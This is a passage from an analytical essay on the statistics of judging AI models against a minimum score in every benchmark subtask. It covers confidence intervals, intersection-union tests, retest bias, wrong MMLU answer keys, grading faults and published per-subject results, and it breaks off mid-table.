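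Differences between subjects do not add to the standard error if the evaluator always tests the same subjects. MMLU's 57 subjects are fixed, so the gap between law and chemistry does not increase the standard error of either score or of their mean. When Qiu varied the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in samples from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 58% of the time. With a fixed mix, they covered it 99% of the time.

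Running the model several times on the same questions is cheaper than writing new ones, but it removes only part of the error. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its score is

(variance between questions + average variance between runs/K)/n.

Suppose the choice of questions and the randomness between runs contribute equally to the variance of a single-run score, for a subject with 100 questions and a true score of 80%. The standard error falls from 4.0 points with one run to 3.2 with four, and no number of runs can bring it below 2.8. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, more runs don't reduce the error at all. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns against using the spread between runs as the only error bar, because it leaves out the error from the choice of questions.

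Wang also found that variation between runs is typically the larger part when two models are compared on the same questions, where differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Those differences don't cancel when an evaluator compares one model with a fixed minimum of 75%, so the finding doesn't show that repeated runs would solve most of the problem in that case.

Lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, doesn't help much either. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and averaging over runs can no longer reduce it.

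The choice of questions is a source of error unless the evaluator cares only about those particular questions. Wang gives the example of a driving test with published questions. Read literally, the Metaculus criterion also concerns only a particular set of questions, so enough repeated runs would show whether a system meets it, but not whether the system knows law.

### What counts as proof?

So far, a system has passed a subtask if its observed score reached the minimum. An evaluator who wants evidence that the true score reaches the minimum could require the lower confidence bound to reach it. A more lenient evaluator might fail a system only if its score is significantly below the minimum.

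The table compares these rules for 57 subjects with 100 questions each, using exact binomial tests at the 5% level. The first system has a true score of 74% in one subject and is almost perfect in the rest, so it should fail. The second has a true score of 85% in every subject and should pass.

| Requirement in each subject | Right answers needed out of 100 | Pass rate, one subject at 74% | Pass rate, all subjects at 85% |
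|---|---|---|---|
| Not significantly below 75% | 68 | 93% | almost 100% |
| Observed score at least 75% | 75 | 46% | 84% |
| Significantly above 75% | 83 | 2% | practically zero |

The lenient rule treats a lack of evidence as a pass, so a shorter test makes it easier to satisfy. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated the same choice for a company that wants to replace a model without losing performance on any group of tasks. The new model was slightly worse than allowed in one of 32 groups, with 512 examples in each. A rule that blocked only detectable harm released it 99.7% of the time, partly because adjusting for the number of groups raised the evidence needed to block a release. A rule based on observed scores released it 41% of the time, and a rule that required proof of acceptable performance in every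 group released it 2.6% of the time.

Even a good system needs many questions to pass the strictest rule reliably. To pass 95% of the time, a system needs a true score of about 92% in every subject with 100 questions per subject, or about 81% with 1,000. A system with a true score of 80% would need about 1,600 questions per subject, two and a half times as many as it would need under the rule on observed scores.

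### The intersection-union test

The strictest rule involves 57 statistical tests, but each test can keep its usual threshold, even though running many tests usually requires making each one stricter. Berger gave the general argument in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980) and published a journal version in 1982. Berger's example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability.

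The evaluator tries to reject the hypothesis that the system's true score is below the minimum in at least one of the 57 subjects. This hypothesis is a union of 57 possibilities, and the evaluator rejects it only if the system passes all 57 tests, which is an intersection, hence the name "intersection-union test". Suppose the system's true score in chemistry is below the minimum. It then passes the chemistry test by luck at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass 56 more tests can't make an overall pass more likely, so the overall chance of a false pass is also at most 5%.

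The argument holds even if scores in different subjects aren't independent, for example when an awkward prompt format shifts them all together. But each test must be valid by itself, so the choice of interval and the treatment of related questions matter. The chance of a false pass comes closest to 5% when one true score is just below its minimum and the others are very high. A system that is slightly too weak in many subjects has practically no chance of passing.

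The any-subtask rule needs a correction because a single success is enough. If 57 true scores were all at the threshold, and each independent test had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (2014), Berger corrects readers who had confused the two methods, which have nearly the same name.

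The intersection-union test controls false passes regardless of the number of subjects, but false fails become more common as subjects are added. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and an allowed drop of three points. Every proposed replacement failed certification, even in a series of runs where further training had raised average accuracy. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) uses a simple model of release decisions to prove that if an AI model must pass every test in a suite, the share of good models that pass tends to zero as the suite grows, at a rate that depends on the correlation between tests.

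Combining the tests more cleverly won't recover much. Berger cites a 1952 theorem by Lehmann which shows that, under fairly mild conditions, no other rule with the same protection passes good products more often, as long as a higher score never turns a pass into a fail. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs more powerful tests for normal data. But where Lehmann's theorem applies, any such test must sometimes fail a system for scoring higher in one subject. An evaluator would struggle to defend that to a developer, so the practical remedy is to use more questions.

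### Co-primary endpoints in clinical trials

Drug regulators have long dealt with the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires some drugs to show an effect on two or more outcomes, called co-primary endpoints. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of migraine, where a trial can require a drug to increase both the share of patients free of headache after two hours and the share who no longer have their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea.

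The guidance confirms that this creates no multiple-testing problem, because the trial succeeds only if every endpoint does. But it reduces the trial's power, the chance of success if the drug works. If each of two independent endpoints has 80% power, the trial has only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The guidance suggests designing each endpoint for about 90% power, which gives 81% overall.

The table extends the calculation to more endpoints, assuming they are independent, have equal effects and are each tested at the usual one-sided 2.5% level. Sample size is proportional to (1.96 + z)², where z is the normal quantile for the power each endpoint needs.

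| Endpoints that must all succeed | Power needed for each, for 80% overall | Sample size per endpoint, relative to a single endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 89% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 93% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 97.8% | 2.0 |
| 57 | 99.6% | 2.7 |

A clinical trial can measure every endpoint on the same patients, so even 57 endpoints would require only 2.7 times as many patients. A benchmark needs separate questions for each subject, so the same statistical rule multiplies the total number of questions by 57 × 2.7, or about 155.

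The FDA advises careful consideration before using more than two co-primary endpoints. It also doesn't allow trials to make up for the lost statistical power by raising the significance level of each test from 5% to 6% or 7%, because every endpoint is critical. The same reasoning could apply to AI evaluations. If a subject is too unimportant to justify the questions needed to test it properly, a low score on it probably shouldn't be enough to fail the model.

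### Estimating the lowest true score

An evaluator may want to estimate a system's weakest true score as well as reach a verdict. The lowest observed score underestimates it on average, whether the true scores are equal, as in the earlier example with three subjects, or different. This is because the observed score in the truly weakest subject is correct on average, and the lowest observed score is never higher than that score and is sometimes lower.

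The size of the bias depends on how many subjects are close to the bottom. For the system with 80% in all 57 subjects, the bias is almost ten points with 100 questions per subject and about three with 1,000. For a system with 75% in one subject and 90% in the other 56, it is about a tenth of a point, because the weak subject nearly always has the lowest score. Applying the same correction to every system would therefore make a system with one truly weak subject look much better than it is.

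Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) encountered this bias with only four groups in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. They adjusted image classifiers to output sets of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time in every group. Average coverage was 90.2%, but the worst group's coverage was 1.8 to 4.5 points lower, about what chance alone would produce. Someone who looked only at the worst group could easily have concluded that the method had failed.

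A valid lower bound is easier to find than an unbiased estimate. If the evaluator computes a one-sided 95% lower bound for each subject, the lowest of these is also a 95% lower bound for the lowest true score, with no correction needed. This works because the bound for the truly weakest subject is correct 95% of the time, and the lowest bound can't be higher than that one. The result can be very cautious, though. If the 80% system gets 71 out of 100 in its worst subject, its lower bound is about 63%.

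### Retesting the worst subject

Suppose a system fails because of one bad chemistry score and the developer asks for a retest in chemistry with fresh questions. The new score is an unbiased estimate of the system's true score in chemistry. It will probably be higher even if the system hasn't changed, because chemistry had the lowest score partly by chance. For the system with a true score of 80% in every subject, the worst subject's score should rise by almost ten points on a retest. A developer who gave the model extra chemistry training before the retest might attribute the whole increase to the training.

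The retest also replaces one bias with another. Chemistry may not be the subject with the lowest true score, and if it isn't, even a perfect measurement of it would overstate the minimum. And the developer has no reason to request retests of subjects that passed by luck.

The earlier system with a true score of 74% in one subject and nearly perfect scores elsewhere passes the rule on observed scores 46% of the time. If a failed subject gets one retest and the new score replaces the old, the false-pass rate rises to 71%. With two retests, it rises to 84%. Unlimited retests make the rule almost meaningless. A system at 74% in all 57 subjects has practically no chance of passing at the first attempt, but if it can keep retaking only the subjects it failed, it has an 89% chance of passing all 57 within ten rounds.

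Retests do help good systems. One retest per failed subject raises the 80% system's pass rate from 0.5% to about 65%, so retests can be a sensible part of a rule if the evaluator decides beforehand how many to allow and how to count them. Combining the old and new answers is stricter than replacing the old score. If the system must get at least 150 of the 200 combined answers right, the pass rate is about 30% for the 80% system and 56% for the one with a subject at 74%.

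If the evaluator chooses the retest rule after seeing the results, nobody can calculate these error rates, because they depend on what the evaluator would have done with other results. Under the FDA's guidance, the analysis plan should not change once researchers know which patients received the drug. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to model releases. In their procedure, a failed test ends the attempt, and a repaired model needs either new data or a sequential plan fixed in advance.

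They also simulated a developer with 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than allowed, who tests each at the 5% level and releases any that passes. The developer released a bad model 97.5% of the time. The real rate would be lower, because the candidates' errors were independent in this simulation and real versions of one model would resemble each other. Testing each candidate at the 0.05% level instead reduced the simulated rate to 3%.

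The same correction works for retests. An evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of a false pass over five complete attempts can test at the 1% level each time. With 100 questions per subject, a system would then need 86 right answers in each subject instead of 83.

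## What do wrong answer keys and shared errors do to the lowest score?

Adding questions reduces chance error, but it can't correct a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, a system that knows the answer loses the mark every time. Faulty prompts, grading mistakes and failed runs can also lower a capable system's score. Such errors often cluster in a few subtasks, where they reduce the lowest score far more than the average.

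### Wrong keys in MMLU

MMLU provides some of the best evidence. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, and 14 experts checked all 5,700 by hand. The experts searched for each question's original source, compared the source's answer with MMLU's, and judged which to accept. If they found no source, they looked for evidence in textbooks and on government websites. The relabelled question set is called MMLU-Redux.

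The experts sorted faulty questions into five types: an unclear question, unclear options, no right option, several right options, and a wrong key. They first checked whether the question was clear and then whether the options were. One econometrics question, for example, was unclear because it refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. If the wording was clear, they counted the right options. They recorded a wrong key only if exactly one option was right and MMLU's key gave a different one.

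Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, a figure that gives more weight to subjects with more questions. With subjects weighted equally, it is 5.9%, or 338 of the 5,700 questions they checked. Of these 338, 157 had unclear wording or options, 39 had several right answers, 35 had no right answer, and 107 had a wrong key. About half of the wrong keys were in two subjects, with 33 in Virology and 21 in College Chemistry. No other subject had more than six.

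Of 100 Virology questions, 57 were faulty: 33 had wrong keys, 16 were unclear, four had several right answers and four had none. Many of the wrong keys belong to easy questions, such as one that describes a pandemic and asks for the word. Another question asks for the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, and MMLU's key is to send European and American army teams into West Africa. Gema and colleagues suspect that most of these mistakes arose when someone copied the questions from a textbook's quizzes. In College Chemistry, copying turned part of some longer questions into option A and pushed out option D. Such faults cluster by subject because different subjects' questions come from different sources.

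### The highest score that knowledge allows

If a share w of the keys is wrong, a system that always answers correctly scores 1 − w. Now suppose a system answers a share p of four-option questions correctly and picks at random among the wrong options otherwise. Its expected score is

p(1 − w) + (1 − p)w/3,

where the second term comes from mistakes that happen to match a wrong key. Wrong keys lower the score of any system that does better than guessing.

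Other faults lower the score less. If no option is right, even a system that knows everything has to guess, and it matches the key about 25% of the time. If two options are right, it matches about 50% of the time. On an unclear question, its chance of matching could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, depending on how easily it can work out the intended meaning. The table applies these assumptions to the nine subjects with the most faulty questions. The counts are out of 100.

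| Subject | Wrong keys | Unclear | No right answer or several | Ceiling (1 − w) | Expected score with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 33 | 16 | 8 | 67% | 50–62% |
| Logical Fallacies | 3 | 16 | 7 | 97% | 81–93% |
| College Chemistry | 21 | 2 | 2 | 79% | 76–78% |
| Professional Law | 2 | 5 | 11 | 98% | 89–93% |
| Human Sexuality | 2 | 12 | 3 | 98% | 87–96% |
| Business Ethics | 0 | 14 | 0 | 100% | 90–100% |
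| Formal Logic | 1 | 1 | 11 | 99% | 92–93% |
| Human Aging | 0 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 91–100% |
| Global Facts | 5 | 3 | 4 | 95% | 90–92% |

A model relying on knowledge alone therefore could not reach a minimum of 75% in Virology, could barely reach it in College Chemistry, and could comfortably reach it in the other seven subjects.

The Virology result doesn't depend on an unlucky sample. The full subject has 166 questions, so a system can miss at most 41 and still score 75%. The sample has 33 wrong keys, so 75% is possible only if the other 66 questions have at most eight, and the same error rate predicts 22. The experts could also have misjudged some keys. Three of them agreed less about which questions were faulty in Virology than in College Chemistry, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.67 compared with 0.95. But they would have to be wrong about eight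 of the 33 keys for the ceiling to reach 75%.

Actual scores fit the calculation. Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models from 2023 and 2024. None scored above 60% in Virology overall, but all ten scored between 86% and 93% on the 43 sound questions.

College Chemistry has exactly 100 questions, so the experts checked all of them. They found 75 sound ones, so a system that made no mistakes would only just reach a 75% minimum. Even if a system matched the key on all four unclear or unanswerable questions, it would need to get 71 of the 75 sound ones right, or about 95%.

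Wrong keys lower the ceiling on the 57-subject mean only slightly, to 98.1%. With the other faults included, a system with perfect knowledge should still average between 95% and 97%. It would easily meet the 90% mean in the Metaculus question but fail the old 75% minimum because of Virology. The 33 wrong keys in Virology lower that subject's ceiling by 33 points but the mean's by only 0.6. Knowledge alone was not enough to meet the 80% minimum in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet in either Virology or College Chemistry.

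A longer test would make a system with perfect knowledge more likely to miss the 75% threshold. Suppose an evaluator drew 100 fresh Virology questions, a third of them with wrong keys on average. The system would reach 75% about 5% of the time, when the draw included unusually few wrong keys. With 1,000 questions, it would practically never pass.

### Can a system pass by memorising the wrong keys?

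A model trained on MMLU's answer keys could repeat them, including the wrong ones. In the Virology sample, a system with perfect knowledge would need to match at least eight of the 33 wrong keys to reach 75%. So it was possible to reach the minimum, but a pass would be better evidence of memorisation than of expertise in virology.

Models seem to have seen many of the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models by hiding a wrong option and asking them to reconstruct it, which is hard to do without having seen the question. This flagged 72.5% of the sampled MMLU questions, compared with 5% expected by chance, and most models also scored lower when the questions were reworded. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a similar test on three newer models and found much lower rates on newly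 written questions than on existing benchmarks. But the rates on new questions weren't zero, and the paper suggests that some options are predictable, so the 72.5% probably includes some correct guesses.

A model may have seen a question without memorising MMLU's key, though. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searched huge collections of web text for benchmark questions, cites MMLU as a benchmark whose questions also appear in other online sources. Where MMLU miscopied a key, the original source still has the right answer. A model that had memorised the virology textbook's own quiz would answer correctly and be marked wrong. It would gain from the wrong key only if it had learned that key from a copy of MMLU.

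Gema and colleagues found a possible sign of memorisation in Professional Law and Formal Logic, where some models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better. I don't find this very persuasive, because the two samples together contain only three wrong keys. Most of their faulty questions have several right answers, and an informed system would often match the key on those anyway. Virology is a better test. A model that had memorised the Virology keys should have scored well above 62%, and none of the ten did. Newer models could have memorised more.

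Corrected keys allow a more direct check, since a model that repeats a memorised key should score lower against the corrected one. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) applied this check to tests where models identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. It concluded that leading models were not just repeating the published labels, though it calls this evidence rather than proof.

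### Faults in the testing process

Faults can also arise while the evaluator runs the test, and prompt format can affect every subtask at once. When Hong, Kim and colleagues built a cleaner version of KMMLU, a Korean counterpart to MMLU, they noticed that some reasoning models scored lower with Korean prompts than with English ones (*From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro*, 2025). They tried both languages for those models and reported the better result. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark about reading tables, instead averages over 35 prompt formats per question, so a model that succeeds in only one format gets 1/35 of the credit.

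Grading errors can also distort scores. If software fails to extract the final answer from a model's response, a correct response counts as wrong. For open-ended questions, another model often compares the response with the key. If that model rejects a share f of right answers, the ceiling falls to 1 − f, just as it does with wrong keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced many wrong labels to format checkers and older automatic judges, which sometimes rewarded a response for satisfying a formal rule even though another response was better. A grading model can also fail to return a grade. According to Lantern's summary of a 2026 study of content moderation, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every grading request on safety grounds, while two other models completed them all.

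The tested model's refusals are particularly likely to cluster, because safety filters react to subject matter. Gema and colleagues' results include a probable example. On HELM, Stanford's public leaderboard, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% in Human Sexuality, while the eight models from other developers scored between 86% and 94%. With the faulty questions removed, it scored 94%. The two scores must come from different sets of answers, because 94% of the 83 remaining questions is 78 right answers, while 37% of all 131 is only about 48.

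Stanford NLP's file server lists HELM runs of an earlier version of the model under the label "gemini-content-blocking". That version scored 40% in Human Sexuality. The listing is for a mathematics test, so it doesn't prove that a filter blocked the Human Sexuality answers, but that seems the most likely explanation. Whatever the cause, a loss of 57 points in one of 57 subjects lowers the mean by one point, but under a 75% minimum it turns a comfortable pass into a failure by 38 points.

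In the same table, GPT-4 scores 91% on all the Human Sexuality questions and 43% on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues treat this drop as a sign of how much MMLU's errors matter, but one set of answers can't produce both scores. A score of 91% means about 12 mistakes in total, while 43% on the sound questions alone would mean 47. A failed run or a processing error is a more plausible explanation for the drop.

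A fault too small to notice in the mean can decide whether a system passes an every-subtask rule. For example, the extraction software might miss 15% of the answers from the system described earlier, which has a true score of 85% in all 57 subjects, with 100 questions in each and a 75% minimum.

| Where the software misses answers | Mean score | Pass rate, at least 75% in every subject |
|---|---|---|
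| Nowhere | 85.0% | 84% |
| 15% of answers in one subject | 84.8% | 26% |
| The same number, spread evenly over 57 subjects | 84.8% | 81% |

An average rule gives the same result whether the lost answers are in one subject or spread over all of them. A fault that lowers the score by d points in each of j of the k subtasks lowers the mean by jd/k points, but it can lower the minimum by d. A fault that affects every subtask equally lowers the mean and the minimum by the same amount.

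Whether a refusal should count as a wrong answer depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A refusal is a real failure if the aim is to measure how useful the system will be to virologists. If the aim is to measure what the system knows, refusals are closer to missing data, and the evaluator should at least report how many there were in each subtask.

### Audits of other benchmarks

Faults also cluster in benchmarks and exams other than MMLU. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions from Arabic benchmarks. The share ranged from 0.6% in a benchmark about culture to 18.2% in a medical one. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, an audit found that two of the 25 multiple-choice keys in a high-school exam were wrong, but it found no errors in two other exams. If these benchmarks or exams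 were treated as subtasks with a common minimum score, that minimum would be harder to reach in some than in others.

Faulty questions can also raise scores. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the KMMLU test questions and found faults in 7.66% of them. Models did better on questions that revealed their own answers than on sound questions, while the other kinds of fault lowered scores. In a subtask with many questions that reveal their answers, an incompetent system could reach the required minimum.

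Building a very hard benchmark by selecting questions that models fail also selects for wrong answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in eight broad fields. Its journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that the organisers kept only questions that leading models couldn't answer, which reduced more than 70,000 attempts to about 13,000 candidates for human review. If 3% of the original keys had been wrong and no model had matched them, all of those roughly 2,100 questions would have passed the filter, and reviewers would have had to find them among the candidates, where they made up about 16%.

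The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam seem to have missed quite a few errors. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) certified 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs concerned only the published explanation, so not all of the uncertified questions had wrong keys. Among questions that failed the first check, the answer was invalid in 37% of those in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the *HLE-Verified* reviewers mostly couldn't decide, so a published ceiling for those fields would be little more than a guess.

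GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on questions whose statement or answer had been corrected, and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only set. Other models gained similar amounts. The gains were largest in physics and in biology and medicine. They are also further evidence that the models had not memorised the answer keys, because models that had learned the original answers should have lost marks where those answers were corrected.

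Faulty questions often matter less for comparing models than for judging one model against a fixed minimum, because a fault that lowers every model's score by ten points leaves their order unchanged but makes more of them fail. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that removing 125 questions with suspect keys raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and barely changed their order. Gema and colleagues did find large changes in rank. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, moved from 16th to first in Virology. But it started only three points behind the leader, and on the 43 sound questions the ten models differed by at most about three right answers, so much of the change in rank could be chance.

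### Repairing the questions

Automatic methods can help find faults, but they can't yet replace expert review. In Gema and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Opus with passages retrieved from a search index found 84% of the faulty questions but also flagged many sound ones. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tried statistical signals on 373 MMLU questions and found between two and four of the nine that experts had marked as faulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* uses statistics only to choose questions for experts to inspect. Newer models are probably better at finding faults, but most published comparisons with expert labels are small.

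Correcting a faulty question is better than deleting it. Deleting the faulty questions would leave only 43 in the Virology sample, and a system with a true score of 85% would fail the 75% minimum about 5% of the time by chance, compared with 0.3% on 100 sound questions. EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, scores the second version of MMLU-Redux with corrected keys and allows for questions with several right answers. This removes most of the artificial ceiling without shortening the test.

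The choice of which questions to audit can introduce its own bias. The *Jais 3* audit looked at questions that at least one strong model had failed, and *Beyond Accuracy* at those that at most one model had answered correctly. This is an efficient way to find wrong keys that lower scores, but it will usually miss leaked answers and wrong keys that models happen to match. As with retests, an every-subtask rule gives a developer an incentive to question the keys only in the subject its model failed. An audit of a random sample from every subject, like the one behind MMLU-Redux, finds faults that raise scores as well as those that lower them.

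## What do published per-subject results show under each rule?

In most published tables, a model's lowest subject score is much further below its average than chance error alone would explain. The two rules rank models in nearly the same order, because a model with a higher average usually also scores higher in its weakest subject. The rules differ much more often on whether a given model passes than on how models rank.

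### MMLU and its successor

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged 43.9%. Its subject scores ranged from 26% in College Chemistry, about what guessing would earn, to 69% in US Foreign Policy. Every MMLU subject has at least 100 test questions, so if GPT-3's true score had been 43.9% in all 57 subjects, the standard error of each score would have been at most 5 points. The expected lowest score would then have been about 32% and the expected highest about 55%. GPT-3's actual range of 43 points was nearly twice what sampling error alone would produce.

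Nine of the model's ten weakest subjects involved mathematics or calculation, another sign that the spread was real. The wrong answer keys in College Chemistry explain little of the spread. A model that would score 30% with correct keys loses less than two points to the 21 wrong ones, because it would be guessing on most questions anyway.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* shows its 57 subject scores only in a chart. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists subject scores for three sizes of Google's open Gemma models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The table below covers 20 of those subjects and uses the scores the models got when they answered directly, without reasoning first.

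| | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 20 subjects | 59.2% | 75.5% | 78.5% |
| Highest subject (High School Psychology) | 80% | 91% | 92% |
| Electrical Engineering | 51% | 63% | 67% |
| Formal Logic | 40% | 51% | 56% |
| Virology | 47% | 52% | 54% |
| Global Facts | 26% | 36% | 48% |
| Subjects at 75% or more | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The largest model passes an average rule with a threshold of 75%, but misses a 75% minimum by 27 points. To see how much of that shortfall could be bad luck, suppose that its true score is 78.5% in every subject and that each subject has 100 questions. The standard error of a subject score is then

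√(0.785 × 0.215/100) = 4.1 points.

The lowest of 20 equally good subjects falls 1.87 standard errors below the mean on average, so its expected score is

78.5 − 1.87 × 4.1 = 70.8%.

The lowest observed score is 48%, which is 30.5 points below the mean, and chance accounts for only 7.7 of those points. The 20 scores have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so their variance is 157, while the average squared standard error is 15. Real differences between subjects therefore account for about 90% of the variance, and the true scores have a standard deviation of √(157 − 15), or 11.9 points.

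Both calculations overstate the role of chance because most MMLU subjects have more than 100 questions. The 20 subjects include hardly any mathematics, so the model's lowest score across all 57 subjects could be lower.

*YourBench* (2025), which describes a tool for generating test questions from documents, is one of the few publications that print a standard error beside each subject score. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B (2024) scored 93% in Astronomy, 91% in Sociology, 91% in World Religions and 56% in Virology, where the standard error was 3.9 points. A Qwen model of the same size had scored 85% in Astronomy and 55% in Virology a year earlier. Astronomy improved by nearly nine points and Virology by less than one, as we would expect if errors in the answer key were limiting Virology scores.

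The same models also answered newly generated questions on those subjects. Qwen2.5 72B scored 65% on the new Virology questions, its second-best result of the four subjects, and 52% on the new Sociology questions. The new questions were much harder in some subjects than in others, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. But a minimum score for every subject would have failed the model for Virology on the old questions and for Sociology on the new ones.

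The lowest score also depends on how the benchmark's designers divide it into subjects. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), a study of models' answers in different languages, merges MMLU's subjects into broader groups of 289 to 1,461 questions. Its Biology group combines Virology, High School Biology, Human Aging, Human Sexuality and College Biology. Gemma 27B averages 76.5% across all of these except College Biology, so it could well have met a 75% minimum for Biology despite scoring 54% in Virology. Larger groups reduce chance error, but they also average away some of the gaps that a minimum is meant to expose.

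MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 860 per subject. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reprints some early results, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 69.0% overall, 77.2% in psychology, 50.8% in law and 48.7% in another of the six disciplines listed. With this many questions, chance alone would put the lowest of 14 subjects less than three points below the mean.

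| Model and test | Subtasks | Questions in each | Mean | Highest | Lowest | Lowest expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, MMLU | 57 | 100 or more | 43.9% | 69% | 26% | 32% |
| Gemma 27B, part of MMLU | 20 | 100 or more | 78.5% | 92% | 48% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, part of MMLU | 4 | about 150 to 200 | 82.8% | 93% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 14 | about 860 on average | 69.0% | 77% or more | 49% or less | 66% |

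Newer results on MMLU-Pro are mostly averages. The evaluation company Vals AI ran the benchmark on new models until 2026, when it retired the test because scores no longer distinguished them. The best score on Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* page is 92.38%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That figure is the unweighted mean of the 14 subject scores, so a model could score 75% in law and still reach it by averaging only 93.7% in the other 13 subjects.

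### Subtasks with only a few questions

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, provides far less data on each subtask. Its public set has 220 tasks, five for each of 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo, with a human professional's for the same task. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) sampled three deliverables per task from every model and had three experts grade each one. The experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the professional's, the highest share of any model tested.

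The results by occupation appear only as a chart, in which some occupations have low win rates for every model and others are near parity. If Claude Opus 4.1 had a 47.6% chance of a win or tie on every task, and the nine comparisons for each task always agreed, each occupation's score would rest on five independent results. The model would lose all five in a given occupation about 4% of the time, and it would have an 83% chance of scoring zero in at least one of the 44 occupations.

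If the nine comparisons for each task were fully independent, each occupation's five tasks would give 45 results, and the lowest occupation's win rate would average about 31%. The real figure must be somewhere in between, since two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A win rate close to zero in one occupation is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do that job. Low win rates for every model are better evidence that those five tasks are hard for AI systems, but they don't show that the whole occupation is hard, because all the models attempted the same tasks.

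The full version of GDPval has at least 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations. Even so, a model that was equally good at every occupation would score about 28% on its lowest one by chance, if all the comparisons for a task agreed.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) states that the model outperforms professionals at tasks "spanning 44 occupations", based on an average of 70.9% wins or ties, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. That average is compatible with losing most comparisons in several occupations. Five tasks per occupation are also too few to show whether this happened. Even if a model had a 70.9% chance of success on every task, and the comparisons for each task agreed, there would be about a 71% chance that it succeeded on no more than one of the five tasks in at least one occupation.

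The lowest score also tends to come from a small subtask. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) tests models on several stages of research in ten scientific subjects. In its computational experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0% in chemistry and 44% in materials science. DeepSeek-R1's lowest score was 10%, in energy, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 20%, in chemistry. The scores in energy and chemistry are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten tasks or fewer in chemistry and about ten in energy. Life science scores differ by much smaller steps, consistent with 80 tasks, and were never close to the lowest.

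DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 21% across the ten subjects. If its true score in chemistry were also 21%, it would score zero about 9% of the time on a ten-task test and about 30% of the time on a five-task test. That zero would fail any minimum score above zero, even though it could easily be due to chance.

### Humanity's First Exam

A rule can also require a model to succeed every time it tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied such a rule to tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original and three variants that test the same skill but change details such as the names or the picture. The benchmark includes an original only if at least three of four people solved it without help.

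Eighteen models each attempted every prompt six times. From these attempts, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. This is an every-subtask rule with 16 subtasks of one question each. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right.

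Gemini 4 Carbon had a single-try accuracy of 95.6%. If all 16 answers were independent and equally likely to be right, its score under the product rule would be 0.956¹⁶, or 49%. The observed score was 80.5%. The table also gives an intermediate prediction, which uses the observed chance of four right answers to one prompt and assumes independence only between the four prompts.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right if every answer were independent | All 16 right if only the four prompts were independent | All 16 right, observed |
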